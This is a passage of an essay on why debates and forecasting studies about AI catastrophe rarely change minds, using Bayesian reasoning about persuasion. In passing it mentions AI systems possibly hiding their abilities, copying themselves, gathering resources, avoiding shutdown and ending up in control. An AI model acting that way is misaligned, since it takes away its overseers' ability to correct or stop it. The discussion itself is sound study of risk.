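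The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. Support for the motion would fall by three points if 3% switched to the sceptics and nobody switched the other way, but also if 23% switched to the sceptics and 20% switched away from them. The results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, declares LeCun and Mitchell the winners based on the same three points. However, the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so people had to vote later by email. Nobody outside Munk Debates knows how many did, and the whole change could be due to who chose to reply.

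Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought Bengio and Tegmark had much better arguments but their opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, had more familiar ones, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology. One reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had argued better but still moved towards Bengio's position. This reader already knew and agreed with everything the sceptics said, but thought Bengio had made a few good points. If other people listened the same way, the vote is a poor guide to which side argued well.

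### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

The best-documented change of mind took about three years. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was one of the heads of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, now called MIRI.

Karnofsky had three main objections. First, MIRI hoped to work out in theory how to give an extremely powerful AI safe goals. He thought that even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people found no fault in the theory, the chance of disaster when the AI was switched on would be over 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. Second, he thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a *tool* that gives advice rather than an *agent* that acts. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but isn't designed to trick anyone into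 taking it. He thought a very advanced AI could work the same way. Third, he thought MIRI's predictions about the future were too specific, and he was over 90% confident that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

By then Karnofsky had talked at great length with MIRI's supporters, and these talks seem to have made him more sceptical. At first he assumed he must be missing something, but after hearing no good answer to his objections, he decided they were sound.

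By 2016 Karnofsky was an advocate for work on AI risk. He was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the 2023 study, and he writes in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his new views were a major reason it took up this work. The change has lasted. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he now works at Anthropic on its policy for developing powerful AI safely.

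Holden Karnofsky's view changed most on why so few experts shared MIRI's concern. In 2012 he assumed that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how he gave up this assumption after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no definite reasons to dismiss it.

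In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unpersuasive. Karnofsky also saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools, which made him doubt that it explained their lack of interest. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

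A change like this can be large even if someone hears no new argument. Suppose a donor would give an alarming claim a credence of 20%, odds of 1 to 4, if she knew nothing about what experts thought. She then hears that hardly any of them endorse it. She takes this to mean that they have examined the claim and rejected it, which she considers ten times as likely if it is false:

1/4 × 1/10 = 1/40, a credence of about 2.4%

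If she later learns that most of them never examined it, their silence no longer counts against the claim, and she goes back to 20%.

Conversation mattered to Karnofsky in large part because his friends could tell him about their colleagues. He relied on what they said about that, but judged the arguments himself.

Karnofsky also gives other reasons for changing his mind. The rise of deep learning persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how such systems reach their answers. He had also distrusted any plan that rested on reasoning alone, without trial and error. Reading about the history of philanthropy weakened this distrust, because he found many large successes that had come mainly from careful thought. How far to trust theory was one of the questions that divided the two camps in 2023. Karnofsky's case suggests that people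 can change their minds about it, but he was helped by evidence about philanthropy, which is unlikely to come up in a debate about AI.

This is one man's account of himself. He shared a house with someone who had close ties to the effective altruism movement, and he judged his changing social circle to be a real but minor influence, though people find it hard to judge such influences on themselves. He also wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. His story is on record partly because his view changed, since someone who followed the same events and stayed sceptical would have had much less reason to write about it.

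### A list of agreements

Some people on opposite sides have tried to identify their disagreements, a more modest goal than persuasion. In April 2025 one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In the same month Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop that July, authors from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty when they looked for something to bet on.

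The two groups decided to write down what they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, who had written neither essay, talked to both sides and produced a first draft, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) has eleven points. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should let today's AI control critical systems, and that very fast improvement in secret would be dangerous.

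Two of the points are conditional. AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best people can do. If somebody builds and deploys such an AI within the next decade, it won't be. Both sides can accept these points without changing their views, because they disagree about whether anybody will build and deploy one that soon. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for such an AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

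Nobody reported changing their mind, though that hadn't been the goal. The statement does offer governments several policies that both sides support, and it identifies a possible crux. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, because building and deploying powerful AI also depends on things that better designs can't speed up. They acknowledge that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

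Opponents can also agree on something false. Both sides expected AI to still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the proofs of 2026 have already disproved this, and a reader who trusted the forecast because both sides had signed it would have been misled.

### When there are facts to check

Scientists in an adversarial collaboration can run experiments, but only about a third of those surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported a change of belief. One team found that how it had chosen to analyse the data had caused part of the conflict. Others learned the conditions under which each side's theory held.

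None of the 29 scholars said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved as far as the evidence required. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Beliefs may well have changed less often than the survey suggests, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished their project, and people who had given up on theirs didn't answer.

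The clearest evidence that conversation can change minds comes from research on people who believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with a language model that argued against it. In one experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points in a comparison group that talked to the model about something else.

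In another experiment, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see what made it work.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Usual version, with facts and arguments | 10.9 points |
| Model tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Model keeps its answers short | 13.8 points |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
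| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 points |
| Model tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the usual one, though the groups were too small to reveal modest differences between the others. Back-and-forth wasn't essential either. In one experiment, a full conversation lowered confidence by 14.6 points, and a single message written for the participant lowered it by 11.8.

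People who trusted AI more changed their minds a little more, but the conversations also worked on those who trusted it less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking to an expert and others that they were talking to an AI, and found no difference in how much they changed their minds. People who are given good evidence have less need to trust its source. But Karnofsky had to rely on what his friends told him because he couldn't look up what a whole profession privately thought.

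Participants who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as those who hadn't, unlike the audience at Harvard. A language model can produce so many relevant facts that some will probably be new even to a believer who has heard the usual replies. Participants who remembered the earlier arguments as weak did change their views somewhat less.

Conspiracy theories are usually about events that supposedly already happened, so existing facts bear directly on them. Nobody can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but parts of the question are easier to check, and discussing those parts did sometimes change minds. In the 2022 tournament, participants changed their forecasts when a teammate pointed out a specific fact they had missed.

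The sceptics in 2023 were especially hard to persuade because they had already spent months on the subject in the tournament, the main question had no answer to look up, and they gave little weight to alignment researchers' opinions. They had far more time than the audience at Harvard, but far less than Karnofsky.

### How large were the successes?

Percentage points make some of these changes look much larger than others. The table compares them in odds.

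| Group | Before | After | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience, mean | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 times higher |
| Believers in a conspiracy theory, mean | 80.5% | 65.9% | 2.1 times lower |
| Concerned participants in 2023, median | 25% | 20% | 1.3 times lower |
| Sceptics in 2023, median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 times higher |

Measured by the change in odds, the talk at Harvard moved its audience about as far as the concerned group moved in the 2023 study. The talk looks more successful mainly because its audience started near 50%, where a small proportional change in the odds makes the biggest difference in percentage points. Multiplying the odds by 1.3 raises an estimate of 50% to about 57%, but raises a sceptic's estimate of 0.10% only to 0.13%. The comparison is rough, because it mixes means with medians and the changes in 2023 came partly from the news.

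Even the conversations about conspiracy theories changed the odds by a factor of only about two. A change of that size would move the same sceptic to about 0.2%, and closing the gap that remained at the end of the 2023 study would take about seven such changes in a row. Karnofsky's change may have been that large, but he never gave a number for it.

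## What may an onlooker conclude when nobody is moved?

People have drawn, or could draw, three conclusions from how few minds these exchanges changed. One is that the case for concern is weak, since it failed to persuade good forecasters. Another is that the concerned camp has an insight it can't put into words. The third is that the exchanges were a poor test, so we can learn little about AI from their failure.

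### An argument that good forecasters reject

David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament but not in the 2023 study, defended the first conclusion in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so anyone who relies on one needs a reason to think it is an exception. If the argument can't bring a group of clever people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, that is "an extremely strong signal" that it isn't good enough. He was less sure that this applied to arguments that depend on technical knowledge the forecasters lack. He thought the superforecasters' reaction was a bad sign for estimates much higher than theirs, but he didn't claim that their figure was right.

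Suppose an onlooker gives the concerned side's argument a 50% chance of being sound, meaning good enough to justify a substantial credence in catastrophe. She thinks a sound argument would move sceptics half the time, and an unsound one a tenth of the time. (These figures are invented, as are those in the later calculations.) The argument then fails to move them, which happens to 50% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones:

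0.50/0.90 ≈ 0.56, which takes her from 50% to about 36%

She should lose some confidence, but this is well short of an extremely strong signal.

Mathers may also have expected too much movement. He said he would have felt quite different if the superforecasters had all gone up to 1% or 2%. For someone at 0.1%, that means multiplying the odds by 10 to 20. The conversations about conspiracy theories, where plenty of facts were available, changed the odds by a factor of about two. Hardly any conversation would produce the change Mathers described, however good the argument.

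Mathers's starting point is also disputable. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups in 2023 accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that we would go on surviving alongside something smarter than ourselves. Mathers himself found one short argument for concern more persuasive than the long ones: if we create agents more powerful than us, they could end up in control.

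### An insight that nobody else can see

In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen discusses a similar failure to persuade, in a dispute where he was a participant. He believes that we can't have free will if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do. David Lewis, whom he greatly admired, understood all his arguments for this and still rejected it. Van Inwagen's best guess is that he has some insight that Lewis lacks and that he doesn't know how to communicate. He is inclined to say the same about his political beliefs, because many political disputes, unlike disputes about astrology, have learned, honest and intelligent people on both sides.

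Van Inwagen offers this explanation very tentatively. He is confident only that something must justify him in keeping his beliefs, partly because he doesn't want to end up unable to accept any important philosophical claim. That motive explains why he wants a justification, but it isn't evidence for the one he offers. Lewis could have explained van Inwagen's resistance in the same way.

*Reasonable Disagreement*, on the Overcoming Bias blog, argues on van Inwagen's behalf that philosophers must have some beliefs they can't communicate, because they disagree about many important questions and the beliefs they can communicate don't explain why. Even if this is right, an onlooker can't tell from it whose incommunicable beliefs are true, since a concerned researcher and a sceptic could both have them.

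Suppose she gives a 50% chance that a concerned researcher has a real insight he can't explain. She expects a real insight of this kind to fail to convince critics 90% of the time. She expects an imagined one to fail 80% of the time, because a mistake can be simpler and more appealing than the truth. When he fails,

0.90/0.80 ≈ 1.13, which takes her from 50% to about 53%

A person's failure to convince critics can never add much support to his claim of a real insight if imaginary insights fail 80% of the time. Even if real insights always failed, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.80 = 1.25, which would raise an onlooker's confidence from 50% to 56%. Failure would strongly support his claim only if people with imaginary insights usually won over their critics.

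### How easily good reasons spread

Both calculations depend on how often a good reason would persuade an informed opponent. The table repeats the first calculation with different values for that rate. Each time, the onlooker starts at 50% and thinks an unsound argument would move sceptics 10% of the time.

| How often a sound argument would move sceptics | Her confidence in the argument after it fails |
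|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% |

The top row suits mathematics, where nearly everyone who checks a valid proof accepts it. Philosophy belongs near the bottom if van Inwagen is right. He says in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, an interview in Philosophy Now, that there is no compelling argument for any substantive position in philosophy, with one possible exception. But in science, an argument such as Einstein's sometimes convinces a whole discipline.

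Some parts of the dispute about AI can be tested. Engineers can check whether a model hides its abilities, and a clear result might convince almost everyone. But nobody can yet test what a much more capable system would try to do. The arguments for AI risk eventually persuaded some able people who first resisted them, including Karnofsky and Bengio, but both needed years and were also responding to progress in AI. For a few weeks of discussion with informed sceptics, the 20% row seems about right, and in that row a failure to persuade them lowers confidence in the argument by only three points.

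This offers little comfort to the concerned, because if sound arguments seldom win people over, an onlooker also has less reason to start at 50%. Mathers pointed out that philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince the people who make them but never win over the profession, and he got used to putting little faith in argument. Someone who thinks the AI debate is like philosophy should therefore give less weight both to the failure of the case for concern to persuade sceptics and to how plausible that case sounds.

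### An audience that had already said no

Sceptics may also be the wrong people to test an argument on. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, discuss van Inwagen's account of what makes a philosophical argument successful. Van Inwagen doubts that any argument can turn a determined opponent into a supporter, however rational the opponent is. So he imagines two debaters addressing a neutral listener, and an argument succeeds if it convinces the listener despite the other debater's replies. He thinks all arguments for substantial philosophical conclusions fail even this test. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that calling an argument a failure is then not very interesting, and suggest counting it as a success if it makes the neutral listener somewhat more inclined to agree.

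Neither forecasting study had neutral listeners. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament started with a median estimate of 0.5% for extinction from AI, so most of them were what van Inwagen calls *weighted agnostics*, people who don't rule a claim out but think it very improbable. The sceptics in the 2023 study were even less neutral. The organisers had chosen them for their low estimates in the 2022 tournament, where they had already had months to hear the case for concern.

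Alex Lawsen, who took part in the 2023 study, raised this objection with Mathers, saying that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters is very different evidence from failing to convince ones who were in the study because they disagreed. An onlooker shouldn't conclude much about the arguments when people chosen for their disagreement still disagree after hearing them.

We can put rough numbers on this. The onlooker's confidence was 36% after the argument failed once. If it then failed with a fresh audience, she should apply the same likelihood ratio again:

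0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.31, a credence of about 24%

But people who have already held out for months will probably hold out again. If she thinks they would do so 90% of the time against a sound argument and 95% of the time against an unsound one, the second failure hardly matters:

0.56 × 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.53, a credence of about 34%

Mathers accepted that the sceptics weren't a random sample, but said the superforecasters in 2022 roughly were, and they hadn't changed their views either. The organisers then gave the more sceptical superforecasters more time and different experts, and their views still didn't change. Mathers thought the less sceptical ones probably wouldn't have changed theirs either. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts in the sceptical group, agreed that the sceptics' stability was informative, since they could have started low, found flaws in their early thinking, and raised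 their forecasts by a few points.

Sanders is right that this could have happened, so the result has some value. Mathers's further step is less secure, since some superforecasters may be less sceptical precisely because they are more open to this kind of argument. If so, the sceptics' reaction is a poor guide to how they would react. We can also infer little from this about people who have never heard the arguments, such as the newcomers at Harvard.

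### Whose motives are more suspect?

The concerned were just as hard to persuade of the sceptics' case, and several of them also had strong forecasting records, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. If an argument is probably weak when it fails to persuade good forecasters, the sceptics' arguments are probably weak too. Mathers needs a reason to treat the two failures differently, and he cites bias.

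He thought AI safety researchers had far more at stake than superforecasters, though he claimed only that the situation was "not very symmetric". Lawsen asked why anyone would describe people chosen for their low estimates as having no particular reason to be biased. People can defend a settled opinion even when they have no money or fame at stake.

Mathers is probably right about the people who took part in 2023, though his point doesn't extend to sceptics who build AI for a living. But even a large difference in bias would settle less than he suggests. If the concerned are biased, their confidence is poorer evidence that their argument is good, and their refusal to budge is poorer evidence that the sceptics' arguments are bad. The sceptics' arguments don't get any better. Bias is also only one of eight things that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as affecting how well placed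 someone is to answer a question. Others are the person's evidence, background knowledge and time spent. A biased engineer may still know more about a bridge than an impartial passer-by. (Philosophers have a large literature on how far people should defer to others who are equally well placed, known as the debate over *peer disagreement*.)

Temperament could produce the same stubbornness without any motive. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to meet deadlines and answer emails, which suggests they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. A reader of the institute's summary added that people differ in how dangerous they think the world is. This belief might have little effect on a forecast for 2030, which can draw on concrete evidence, but a large effect on one for 2100. Personality changes slowly,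 so forecasts that depend on it would hardly change in eight weeks. This explanation fits the results, but nobody measured the participants' personalities.

### Was it only the method?

Someone can respond sensibly to a discussion and still end up with a foolish belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jack hears a bump in the night and decides there is an intruder, although he has five pets and an old, noisy house. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. Given what he believed before, this is the right conclusion to draw from the search, but he still has no good reason to think there is an intruder.

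The participants in 2023 could have been in Jack's position. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, the two groups started from different assumptions and got little new evidence about the future of AI from talking and reading comments. Both may therefore have been right to stay roughly where they were, even though at least one group's estimate must have been badly wrong given the evidence available. An onlooker can't tell which group's estimate was wrong from the fact that neither moved much.

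It would be a mistake, though, to blame the method every time. If defenders of an argument can always ask for another study with better experts, no result will ever count against it. After the 2022 tournament, critics said that the participants hadn't engaged enough and that the organisers had picked the wrong experts. The 2023 study addressed both complaints, and the result was much the same. The mood wasn't especially hostile either. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and only four people were dissatisfied.

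The institute has suggested a good test, which is to run a similar project on another subject where people disagree just as strongly. If the format brought people together there, its failure on AI would be more informative. If it failed there too, we would have learned something about the format, and the onlooker could return to roughly her earlier view.

### Better things to watch for

An onlooker can often learn more from what people concede about parts of the question than from their final estimate. Gus, a sceptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that a few other sceptics would find this high. No sceptic finished the study above 2% for catastrophe by 2100. Most of Gus's doubt must therefore be about something else, such as whether such an AI will arrive by then or could succeed. An onlooker who assumed that sceptics find the idea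 of a hostile AI absurd can correct that mistake without deciding which side is right.

Sceptics also conceded a good deal on policy. When participants listed the best arguments for concern, sceptics were much more likely than the concerned to include the need for caution about terrible outcomes, even unlikely ones. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Mathers thought that even a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction would probably justify spending far more on AI safety than the world does. An onlooker may therefore find the two sides closer on what governments should do than their forecasts suggest.

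It also helps to ask for more than one number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose two advisers both put the evidence for a catastrophe at 5%. One puts the evidence against it at 90%, leaving 5% undecided. The other puts it at 30%, leaving 65% undecided. An onlooker who heard only "5%" from each wouldn't learn that the first adviser has found good evidence against a catastrophe, while the second mostly doesn't know.

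She can then ask what would change each person's mind. Riley, in the concerned group, would go from 30% to 35% if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and to about 24% if they didn't. Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, would go up only to 1.3%. Because Flint predicted such a small change in advance, a muted reaction to that finding wouldn't show that it was unimportant. Two other sceptics told the organisers that they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data in the way people do. Companies now train models on images and video as well as text, so she could ask those two whether this counts.

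Finally, an onlooker can check whether people change their minds when they said they would. Their promises aren't always a good guide, as the concerned group's reaction to political attention in 2023 showed. Most of the 2023 questions should have answers by 2030, and the organisers could then ask the same 22 people the main question again. Anyone who has moved about as far as they predicted will have shown that their forecast depends on evidence. The others may have a good excuse, such as a badly worded question, but if they find a new excuse each time, an onlooker can reasonably stop treating their steadiness as evidence about AI.
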